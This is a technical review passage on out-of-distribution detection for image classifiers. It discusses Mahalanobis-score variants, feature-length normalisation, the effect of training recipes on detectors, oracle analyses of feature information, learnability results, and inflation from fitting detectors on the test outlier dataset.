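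Always reading the late layers doesn't solve the problem either. Anthony and Kamnitsas divided the ResNet into four parts at the points where it shrinks its feature maps, and added up the scores within each part. They first rescaled every layer's score by its mean and standard deviation on the training images, so that no layer could dominate the sum. For pacemakers, the AUROC rose steadily from 61.9% in the first part to 76.1% in the last, yet the last hidden layer alone had reached only 57.1%. Women's scans were easiest to detect in the third part, and with VGG-16 both kinds of outlier were easiest to detect in the last part.

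Their proposal is to keep four detectors, one per part, and flag an image if any of them raises an alarm. A pattern visible at only one depth then can't be drowned out by the other layers, as it can in a sum. The price is more false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of ID images and the errors are independent, the four together flag

$$1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$$

To keep the total at 5%, each detector may flag only about 1.3%, so it will miss more outliers. Correlated errors would reduce this trade-off but not remove it.

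On a mixture of pacemakers and women's scans, the four detectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of outliers caught) of 71.4%. A single weighted sum with fitted weights reached 68.1%, and an equal-weight sum without the last hidden layer reached 67.6%. Anthony and Kamnitsas searched for the four thresholds on the same two kinds of outlier, so the three-point gain shows what is possible with the right settings. They did not test whether the same thresholds would catch a third kind of outlier.

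### How long a feature vector should be

Even at a fixed layer, the Mahalanobis score can fail because the features aren't distributed as it assumes. *Mahalanobis++* traces many of these failures to the length of the feature vectors (the square root of the sum of their squared entries).

If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would hardly vary. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th principal direction of the covariance and $\mu_i$ the component of the class mean in that direction. The squared length of a feature vector $z$ then has mean and variance

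$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert^2 = \sum_i (\lambda_i + \mu_i^2), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\lVert z\rVert^2 = \sum_i \big(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\lambda_i\mu_i^2\big)$$

Squared length is a sum over features, so with many features the random deviations largely cancel out. With 1,024 features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of about 45, so almost all lengths fall between 30 and 34. The lengths cluster less tightly if a few directions hold most of the variance, and the size of this effect can be calculated from the real covariance.

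*Mahalanobis++* compares the lengths of real feature vectors with those of vectors drawn at random from the fitted Gaussians. It does this for SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 penultimate features that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. The lengths of the random vectors vary little within a class. The lengths of the real ones vary far more, both within and between classes, and a small share are extremely long. DeiT3, another transformer, has similarly heavy tails, meaning that values far from the class mean are much more common than they would be under a Gaussian.

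The assumption of a shared covariance fits these networks poorly too. *Mahalanobis++* takes the relative difference between each class's variance and the shared variance, and averages the square of this difference over all directions. The result is 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.24 for DeiT3-B, so a class's variance typically differs from the shared one by about 50%. The result is only 0.05 for a vision transformer trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation. The lengths of this transformer's features also cluster about as tightly as the Gaussian model predicts.

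### Why short vectors pass as familiar

On SwinV2-B, the detector's outlier score tends to rise with the length of the feature vector, whether or not the image shows a known class. *Mahalanobis++* demonstrates this by rescaling the features of NINCO images, the outliers, while leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector flags every outlier when the feature vectors are doubled in length, and accepts every outlier when they are halved or shrunk further, all the way to the zero vector.

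It seems odd that a vector of zeros should look like a typical photograph. The reason lies in how the distance adds up. With $d$ features, the average squared distance of the $N$ training images $z_i$ from their own class means is exactly $d$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(z_i-\hat\mu_{y_i})^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\hat\mu_{y_i}) = \mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\hat\Sigma\big) = d$$

With 1,024 features, an ordinary image has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,024 from its class mean, because it deviates a little in every direction. The zero vector deviates only in the direction from the class mean to the origin, and the variance in that direction is large if feature lengths vary a great deal. If that direction is a principal direction of the covariance, with a standard deviation half the length of the mean, the zero vector is two standard deviations away. Its squared distance is then only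 4, so it is scored as far more typical of the class than any real image.

ID images with long features make outliers even harder to detect. The threshold has to accept 95% of ID images, so it must be loose enough to accept many of those with long features, and it then also accepts outliers with shorter features.

*Mahalanobis++* finds that NINCO images tend to have longer features than ImageNet images, contrary to some earlier work, so outliers don't generally have short features. The images with short features are mostly synthetic ones, such as noise or a single flat colour, which cause little activity in the network. This helps explain why Mahalanobis detectors accepted plain black and white images in NINCO's unit tests.

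### Dividing each vector by its length

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to discard the length and keep only the direction:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The class means and the covariance come from these normalised features, and each test image's features are normalised the same way. Normalisation comes before estimation because a covariance estimated from the original features would still contain the variation in length.

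Take an invented class with two features, mean $(10, 0)$, and standard deviations of 4 in the first feature and 1 in the second. Its images all point in roughly the same direction, but their lengths vary widely. Compare a known image that happens to have long features with an outlier that has short ones:

| | Known image | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (20, 1) | (2, 1.5) |
| Squared distance from the class mean | 7.25 | 6.25 |
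| Length | 20.02 | 2.5 |
| Normalised features | (1.00, 0.05) | (0.80, 0.60) |

Before normalisation, the detector gives the known image a higher outlier score than the actual outlier. After normalisation, the known image's feature vector points in almost the same direction as the class centre, while the outlier's points in a clearly different direction. If the second normalised feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1 within the class, the known image is half a standard deviation from the centre and the outlier is six standard deviations away.

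Normalisation hides an outlier that differs from the known class only in length. For example, the features $(2, 0.1)$ and $(20, 1)$ become identical. Whether normalisation helps overall therefore depends on how much useful information the length contains, which has to be tested.

### Results on 44 ImageNet models

*Mahalanobis++* compares the plain and normalised scores on 44 public ImageNet classifiers, using OpenOOD's five outlier datasets for ImageNet. Fitting either score requires no outliers. The table gives FPR95 as plain → normalised, with the threshold set on ID data.

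| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Average of five datasets | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 41.6% → 26.7% | 58.2% → 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7% | 39.8% → 32.5% | 52.5% → 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 88.2% | 27.8% → 18.8% | 34.6% → 18.4% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 84.5% | 25.7% → 28.3% | 31.3% → 35.7% |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 85.1% | 54.2% → 38.2% | 69.8% → 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.5% → 52.0% | 69.9% → 61.0% |
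| Average of all 44 | 84.4% | 42.5% → 34.9% | 53.8% → 42.9% |

The normalised score has a lower average FPR95 on 41 of the 44 models. The average gain is larger on NINCO than on the five datasets together, perhaps partly because several of the others contain known objects, which hide some of the improvement. With SwinV2-B, the plain score did worse than MSP on NINCO (58.2% against 48.2%), but normalisation made it the best of the detectors tested. The relative Mahalanobis score also improves with normalisation, though by less, from 41.8% to 38.9% on average.

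The effect is even clearer on synthetic images. The plain score failed 10 of NINCO's 17 unit tests on SwinV2, 5 on ConvNeXtV2 and 14 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP, while the normalised score passed all 17 on each model.

Two of the three models that got worse are transformers trained with augreg: the base-sized one in the table and a larger one, which went from 21.0% to 23.9%. Their feature lengths were already causing few problems, so normalisation had little to correct. Smaller augreg models did improve, so the training recipe alone doesn't reliably predict whether normalisation will help.

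The augreg and augreg2 networks have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights. They differ only in the learning rate and augmentations used in the final training on ImageNet-1K, so comparing them shows the effect of those choices. The augreg2 network is slightly more accurate, but the plain score's FPR95 on it is more than twice as high. Normalising the features closes over half of that gap, which suggests that the final training raised FPR95 mostly by changing the feature lengths.

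The third exception is ResNet-50, where the average combines two opposite effects. Normalisation lowered FPR95 on the near-OOD datasets from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on the far-OOD ones from 32.2% to 43.0%. For this network, the length of the feature vector apparently helps detect images very different from those in ImageNet.

### Normalising by the right amount

Dividing by the full length is one point on a scale. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide by a power of it:

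$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta = 0$ the features are unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ they all have length 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of lengths 4 and 16 are rescaled to lengths 2 and 4, which reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 2.

The best value of $\beta$ depends on both the network and the outliers, so choosing it by trial would again require outliers for fitting. Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from ID images alone. They measure how many directions the features spread in around a typical point, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the direction with the most variance to the one with the least. They compute the product of these two numbers for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2, and choose the value at which the product has its clearest turning point.

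On 12 transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for the plain score, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen power. The chosen power's small advantage over full normalisation comes partly from networks where full normalisation makes detection worse. On a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, for example, full normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7%, while the chosen power kept it at 35.8%. The method could therefore plausibly serve as a safeguard for networks like the augreg ones.

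Janiak and colleagues also repeated the test using only some directions of the feature space. Some networks came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed nearly all of them. For one transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, most of the useful signal was in the low-variance directions. A fixed rule about which directions to keep is therefore no more reliable than a fixed rule about layers.

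### Fifty-six versions of one network

The augreg comparison involves two training recipes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) extended the comparison to 56 classifiers, all with the ResNet-50 architecture and trained on ImageNet-1K. The recipes included adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to small malicious changes in the image, various kinds of data augmentation, pretraining without labels, and several modern recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy.

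Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every classifier. Five of the eight test sets were the same as in *Mahalanobis++*, and the others were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the synthetic unit tests. They retuned any adjustable detector settings for each classifier on held-out ID and OOD images, so that settings chosen for the standard training recipe would not put classifiers trained with other recipes at a disadvantage.

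Earlier studies reported that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting outliers, but many compared networks of different architectures and sizes and tried only a few detectors, often just MSP. With the architecture fixed, AUROC rises with accuracy until accuracy reaches 76.19%, the level of the standard ResNet-50 recipe, and then declines slightly. The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 below that level, −0.08 above it and 0.04 overall.

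"Declines" may overstate the relationship, since a correlation of −0.08 is close to zero. The pattern is clearer in individual recipes, for which the table gives AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets. In the second row, adversarial training uses an attack of size zero, which amounts to ordinary training.

| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, strong attack | 54.55% | 70.6% |
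| Adversarial, attack size zero | 75.90% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 89.7% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 79.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.14% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.15% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 74.3% |

The last three are modern recipes from two widely used software libraries. Timm A1 and A1h have almost the same accuracy, but their average AUROC differs by nine points. AugMix is more accurate than ordinary training and slightly better at detection, whereas CutMix is more accurate than AugMix but much worse at detection. Above the accuracy of ordinary training, detection depends on how a recipe improves accuracy. Below it, detection improves with accuracy, but the evidence comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, so the trend may not hold for a classifier that is inaccurate for another reason, such as a lack of data.

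Janiak and colleagues also found that a transformer's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs. Transformers that were more than ten points more accurate than others were often no better at detection.

### What the recipes do to the features

MixUp trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended to match, and CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. TorchVision 2 uses both and adds further regularisation. Krumpl and colleagues compared the penultimate features of networks trained with these recipes to those of a standard network. The features became progressively more compressed, with less variance and shorter vectors, from the standard recipe through MixUp and CutMix to TorchVision 2. The share of features close to zero was more than a hundred times as large in the TorchVision 2 network as in the standard one.

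This badly hurts ReAct, which caps large features. The cap relies on a pattern seen in standard networks, where ID images activate the features at a steady level and outliers activate them less strongly but more erratically. As the pattern fades, capping no longer separates the two groups. The table shows FPR95 on iNaturalist. Krumpl and colleagues used the OpenOOD code, so these figures should be the shares of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

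| Detector | Standard | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 30.6% | 57.7% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| ReAct | 16.8% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct's error goes from roughly half that of the largest-logit score to above it. *Mahalanobis++* reports a similar case, a ResNet-50 with 80.9% accuracy on which ReAct had an average FPR95 of 99.4%, compared with 49.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score.

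Krumpl and colleagues also split the variation in AUROC by source. The type of outlier accounts for 34%, as expected given how much MNIST digits and near-OOD photographs differ in difficulty. Another 21% comes from the pairing of detector and classifier, because a detector can do better or worse on a given classifier than their separate averages would predict. The choice of detector alone accounts for 7% and the choice of classifier alone for 10%. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore a rather poor guide to their order on another.

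### Detectors that hold up across recipes

SCALE, a relative of ASH that rescales activations in a late layer, has the best average rank over the 56 classifiers, 5.15 out of 21. But its results vary widely, and it performs at or near its best on the standard network. ReAct and ASH show the same pattern. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that the developers of these methods tuned them, perhaps unintentionally, to the kind of network they are usually tested on.

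GRAM, a method from 2020, has an average rank of 6.54 and is much more consistent. It records how strongly the channels within each of many layers respond together on training images, and flags images that fall outside the usual range. On average, its AUROC is only 1.7 points lower than on the standard network. For fDBD, which uses the distance from an image's features to the classifier's decision boundaries, the drop is 2.2 points. Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance-based and statistical detectors such as GRAM, KNN and the relative Mahalanobis score for networks trained with strong regularisation. A small check on four vision transformers gave similar results.

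These detectors also depend less on whether the classifier is right. MSP separates outliers from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with only 67.7%. KNN reaches 89.1% and 84.0%, and GRAM 89.7% in both cases. But GRAM is no better than chance at telling correct classifications from mistakes (50.0%, against 84.8% for MSP), so it would be a poor choice for failure detection when most images show known classes.

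GRAM's stability suggests that reading many layers helps, but does not settle the question. It is particularly stable on digits, clothing and synthetic images, where many other detectors' results vary most between training recipes. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that such structurally simple outliers stand out in earlier layers and that the final features may lose the relevant information, which fits what Anthony and Kamnitsas saw with grey squares.

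They attribute a detector's stability to the combination of rich features and a score that doesn't depend on how one recipe happens to shape the activations, not to the extra layers alone. KNN reads only the penultimate features and is still fairly stable, which supports this explanation. GRAM differs from most of the other detectors both in the layers it reads and in the statistic it computes, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Running a last-layer version of GRAM on the same 56 networks would separate them.

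## Can a classifier's features reveal unseen classes?

Training optimizes a classifier only to distinguish its known classes. A network can separate cars from trucks without keeping the features that would separate both from a dog. If it discards them, the remaining features can be the same for a dog and a truck, and no score computed from those features can distinguish the two.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that detectors built on ordinary classifiers are misconceived. A feature-based detector measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a confidence-based one measures whether the classifier is uncertain between known classes, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution. The extended version of the paper is *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

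Garrepalli (2022) makes a similar argument in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*. Naming one of $k$ classes takes only about $\log_2 k$ bits of information, or less than four bits for ten classes, so a classifier can discard almost everything else in the image and still succeed. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies whose novelty lies in features the network doesn't capture.

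Training doesn't necessarily remove information that a classifier doesn't need. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, the feature directions that hardly helped with classification were enough to detect images of house numbers. Researchers have to measure how much of this information a network keeps.

### A linear classifier that has seen the outliers

Li and colleagues used two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K, and three outlier datasets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. For each pairing of model and outlier dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features, then tested it on held-out features of both kinds. They call this classifier an oracle because it was trained on outliers, and they treat its AUROC as a proxy for the best any feature-based detector could achieve. They attribute any shortfall from 100% to information missing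 from the features.

A second test measures how much not knowing which features matter worsens detection. Li and colleagues ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance, on the ID and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC on those outliers.

The two tests split the Mahalanobis score's error into three parts. As a hypothetical example, suppose its AUROC is 70% with all features and 82% with the best components, while the oracle reaches 90%. Of the 30 points missing from a perfect score, 10 are then due to information the features lack, 12 to irrelevant directions, and 8 to some other cause.

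In the real test, choosing the components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, this closed almost all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder outliers from ID images, so both kinds of error occur.

### Directions that suit only one outlier dataset

The useful directions differ from one outlier dataset to another. On the smaller transformer, Li and colleagues kept the 32 leading components computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. This improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist considerably worse. Earlier work on the Mahalanobis score had suggested that different directions were useful for house numbers and for CIFAR images, but those results came from different networks, whereas here the conflict appears within one network.

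Balachandran gives a mathematical reason why a detector fitted only on ID data can't avoid this problem. Suppose the ID features follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and the outliers follow the same distribution shifted by $\Delta$. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance then depends on the shift only through its size in units of the ID spread,

$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta \rVert$$

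and not on its direction. A linear classifier trained on the outliers can look along the right direction and ignore the rest.

The difference can be very large. For example, outliers might differ from ID images by three standard deviations in just one of 1,024 independent features. This shift adds 9 to a squared distance that averages 1,024 across images, with a standard deviation of 45.

| Detector | AUROC |
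|---|---|
| Linear classifier that knows the right feature | 98% |
| Mahalanobis distance, all 1,024 features | 56% |
| Mahalanobis distance, 32 features including the right one | 76% |
| Mahalanobis distance, 32 features without the right one | 50% |

Real networks show similar gaps. Balachandran tested a text classifier on a Mac hardware newsgroup missing from its training data. A linear classifier with labelled examples reached 91%, while the better of the Mahalanobis score and KNN reached 57%. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the figures were 95.3% and 63.5%. That ResNet had been pretrained on ImageNet, so training on CIFAR-100 alone might not have produced such informative features.

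The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM are both meant to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only ID data. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues found that both methods improved on the plain Mahalanobis score with ResNets, but performed about the same or worse with transformers. The Mahalanobis score with components chosen for the outliers outperformed both methods.

### Confidence measures doubt between known classes

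Confidence scores have the same limitation because the logits are computed from the penultimate features. They can also lose information that those features contain. A logit is a weighted sum of features, and Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose in *COSTARR* that small weights suppress features that would help separate known from unknown classes. Their detector uses the features both before and after weighting, and they found that it needed both to improve on earlier methods.

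Li and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about which known class is correct from uncertainty about whether any known class is correct. Many ImageNet photographs are ambiguous because they show objects from several classes, and the networks are much less confident about these than about other ID images. When the ID images are limited to such photographs, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD is only about 60%.

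The opposite failure occurs when an outlier gets a confident label. A small network trained to separate CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. With the threshold set on ID data, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5% across 14 larger networks and the three outlier datasets. On ImageNet-OOD, it accepted 83.2% of outliers with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the largest network, a DINOv2 transformer.

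Some of the other examples are weaker. Li and colleagues report near-chance detection on the "striped" category of Textures, but some of those pictures may show zebras, which are a known class. They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Its FPR95 on SNLI was about 95%, as random scores would give. But SNLI has the same task and the same three possible answers, and differs only in the source of its sentences, so a detector meant to find new classes should accept it. QNLI, built from questions about Wikipedia passages, is a fairer test, and the FPR95 in the results table is 83% to 88%.

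### Is the oracle an upper bound?

A linear classifier does not give a true upper bound on detection performance. If ID features cluster at −1 and 1 and the outliers lie at 0, no linear score separates them, but the distance to the nearest class mean separates them perfectly. The oracle also learns from a limited sample, so it could miss the best linear rule. Its remaining error may therefore overstate how much information the features lack.

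A more flexible classifier doesn't always detect outliers better. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, compared linear classifiers with small neural networks, both trained to recognise outliers. The linear classifiers had an average AUROC of 54.3%, and the neural networks 54.2%.

The limit also applies only to the layer the oracle uses. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that they could detect pacemakers much better from earlier layers than from the last hidden layer. If a method can use other layers, Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method.

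An oracle can also make features look more informative about new classes than they are, because it can separate datasets by the general look of their images rather than by class. ImageNet-OOD, whose images were collected in the same way as ImageNet's, therefore gives better evidence than Textures or iNaturalist.

### Is a three-class network typical?

In one of the paper's examples, a ResNet-18 trained only on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10 classified 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis score detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%. In a plot of the two leading components, the dogs almost entirely overlap the cats.

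This network only had to separate cats from two kinds of vehicle, so any sign of an animal would be enough. A network that also has to recognise dogs, foxes and wolves needs finer features, which may also help distinguish an unfamiliar animal. The example also doesn't show that the network's features lack the information to tell dogs from cats. Li and colleagues report no oracle result for it, and the two animals could still differ along directions not shown in the plot.

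Garrepalli ran an oracle test with more classes. He trained 34-layer ResNets on some of the classes in a dataset and used the others as outliers. His oracle was a random forest, a nonlinear classifier made of many decision trees. For comparison, he trained networks on all the classes. The table gives AUROC.

| Known classes | Best ordinary score | Oracle, network trained on known classes | Oracle, network trained on all classes |
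|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10's 10 | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 | 71.7% | 78.9% | 80.9% |

Leaving classes out of training lowered the oracle's score by 8 points with six known classes but by only 2 with 80. This suggests that experiments on networks trained on few classes overstate the loss of information. But the oracle reached only 80.9% even on a network trained on the outlier classes, so the forest probably failed to detect some of the information in the CIFAR-100 features.

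Garrepalli also trained a network to reconstruct its input images as well as classify them, which encourages its features to retain more information. On CIFAR-10, the oracle's AUROC rose to 98.3%, almost the same as with training on all classes, but the best ordinary score rose only to 78.7%. The features now contained nearly all the information needed to detect the outliers, but a detector that had not seen the outliers still couldn't make full use of it.

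### Larger networks and other remedies

Li and colleagues repeated the oracle test on 12 networks. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error shrank slowly with scale and was still over 5% for the largest DINOv2 transformer. That corresponds to an AUROC not far below 95%, so the features contain most of the information a detector would need. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle at every size, and choosing the right components closed much of the gap. For large networks, finding this information seems to be a bigger problem than a lack of it.

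Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain the network's weights are. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as ID data accumulate, although outliers remain just as possible. In a test with three classes, their Bayesian detector got worse as the training set grew, until it did about as well as an ordinary classifier.

Training on outliers encourages the network to learn other features. On CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure improved detection of most new-class datasets, though not of MNIST. It also lowered accuracy on altered or newly collected images of known classes by more than 10%. This is a serious drawback for anyone who needs the classifier to classify such images correctly, but it doesn't show that the detector fails.

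Li and colleagues also tried adding an explicit class for outliers. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It classified bottles and cans as outliers but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. But they used only two outlier classes, and earlier experiments with Outlier Exposure showed that more varied outliers can help a great deal.

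### Modelling the data directly

A generative model estimates the density $p(x)$ of the ID data, so it may seem to avoid the problem. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the probability that $x$ is an outlier depends on a ratio:

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \;\propto\; \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the ID density, so, strictly speaking, the formula gives the odds of OOD against ID. A model of the ID data gives only the denominator.

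Their example has ID values centred at 0 and outliers centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the density of the correct ID model, a Gaussian centred at 0, as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity makes it fit the ID data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 92.1%, because the score then ranks values by how large they are.

The example shows how much it helps to know where the outliers are. If they had been centred at −2, the correct model would still reach 85.5%, while the ruined one would fall to 7.9%. The correct model is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know which side the outliers are on.

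The same conflict can arise with real features. Li and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussians to ResNet-50 features and gradually replaced the covariance with one that treats all directions alike. The fit to ID data worsened, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. However, the normalisation in *Mahalanobis++* made features fit the Gaussian assumption better and usually improved detection.

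A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, detected iNaturalist pictures fairly well but failed badly on Textures. It often reconstructed noisy textures accurately, even though it had never trained on them.

Learning without labels doesn't always solve the problem either. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves that detection must fail if the features a network learns without labels are independent of the labels that define the ID classes. For instance, a network that learned only colours couldn't detect unfamiliar shapes if shape and colour were unrelated.

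### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study the limits of any method that trains only on ID data, whatever features it uses. They call detection learnable if some method, given enough ID data, is guaranteed to get close to the lowest possible error for every combination of ID data and outliers under consideration.

The main obstacle is overlap, meaning that some inputs could come from either distribution. Suppose ID values are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and outliers between 1 and 3. A detector that accepts everything up to 2 misses half the outliers, and one that accepts only values up to 1 rejects half the ID data. If a share $\alpha$ of all inputs are outliers, the two error rates are

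$$\frac{\alpha}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1-\alpha}{2}$$

The first rule is better when outliers are rare and the second when they are common. ID data contain no information about $\alpha$, so even unlimited ID data can't show which rule is better. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when the ID and outlier distributions overlap and the available rules include some that make no errors on ID data alone and some that make none on outliers alone.

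Ruling out overlap isn't enough, because the outliers could still lie in any gap between the training examples. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard neural networks, detection without overlap is learnable in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3072}$ possible CIFAR-sized images, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

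They also identify cases where detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each ID distribution has a single rule that is close to the best for all the outliers that might occur with it. Detection is also learnable under suitable conditions if the outliers always lie at least a fixed distance from the ID data, as in far-OOD detection. KNN is then guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error. They leave near-OOD detection open because ID and OOD data may overlap in some near-OOD tasks.

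Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the analysis to AUROC and again advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They use a weaker definition of learnability, in which the amount of data needed may differ between distributions. Under this definition, a lack of overlap between ID data and outliers still does not guarantee learnability, which disproves a conjecture from the earlier work. Detection is learnable if the two are separated by a fixed distance, or if they do not overlap and at least one has a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

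These results also apply to a detector that uses only a classifier's features. Pictures of cats and dogs don't overlap as images, but their features may overlap in a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The classifier can therefore make a solvable detection problem unsolvable.

### Useful without a guarantee

A detector may still be useful even if it can't be guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error. Li and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 66.5% for MSP, which means it catches about a third of the outliers while flagging 5% of ID images. Flagging 5% of all images at random would catch only 5% of the outliers. Even if most alarms are false because outliers are rare, MSP could help someone who can check alarms easily, but it would be a poor safeguard where every missed outlier is dangerous.

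*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that OOD detectors should be judged on failure detection, where flagging an ambiguous in-distribution image is useful if the classifier has mislabelled it. In *MOOD*, the best family of detectors averaged an AUROC of only 55.3%, even when its best member was chosen separately for each test. Withholding predictions on flagged inputs still removed large errors somewhat more often than withholding predictions at random.

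## Holding out whole datasets: how much of a fitted gain survives

Researchers usually test a fitted detector on new images from the outlier dataset they fitted it on. This catches a detector that has memorised individual images, but not one that has learned to recognise the dataset as a whole. OD-test showed that accuracy drops when the outliers come from a different dataset. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) measures the drop in AUROC instead and investigates what determines its size.

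They borrow a rule from domain generalisation, a field that trains classifiers to work on data from new sources. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) call choosing a method's settings on the test data "oracle selection" and recommend that researchers clearly label any results obtained this way.

### Two fits, one set of test images

Lee and Kang divide the ID evaluation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. For every outlier dataset, they fit the same kind of detector twice:

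| Protocol | Fitted on | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | $A$ and $t_a$ | $B$ and $t_b$ |
| Held out | $A$ and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets | $B$ and $t_b$ |

With SVHN as the target, for example, the same-dataset fit uses half of the SVHN images, while the held-out fit uses images from the other outlier datasets. The other half of SVHN serves as the test set for both detectors, so a difference between their results can't come from easier or harder test images.

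Let $w(t)$ be the AUROC of the same-dataset fit and $h(t)$ that of the held-out fit. The inflation is the average gap over the set $T$ of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\big(w(t)-h(t)\big)$$

If a detector scores 95% on SVHN when fitted on SVHN and 80% when fitted on the other datasets, fitting on SVHN inflates its score by 15 points.

The outlier datasets are OpenOOD v1.5's test sets, five for ImageNet-1K and six for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, Lee and Kang use 11 public networks, including ResNets and vision transformers. For CIFAR-100, they train six architectures three times each with the same recipe. All distances below come from penultimate features scaled to unit length, as in *Mahalanobis++*.

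### A reference score with nothing to fit

Measuring what a fit gains requires a reference score that has no settings. Lee and Kang's reference, VarRatio, uses the squared Mahalanobis distances $d_c$ from an image to all the class means:

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

A high value is suspicious. The variance is useful because an ID image tends to lie close to one class and far from all the others, which makes its distances unequal. An invented example with five classes shows the effect:

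| | Distances to the five classes | Smallest | Variance | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 10, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10 | 256 | −3.2 |
| Outlier | 40, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 40 | 16 | 0.9 |

The idea of using the variance comes from Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, who add it to the usual score with a weight $\alpha$:

$$-\min_c d_c(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

The right $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the distances. Doubling every distance quadruples the variance, so the same $\alpha$ gives the variance twice as much influence. For two ResNet-50 networks that differ only in their training recipe, Lee and Kang found best values of 0.0761 and 0.0073. In VarRatio, doubling every distance adds the same constant to every image's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

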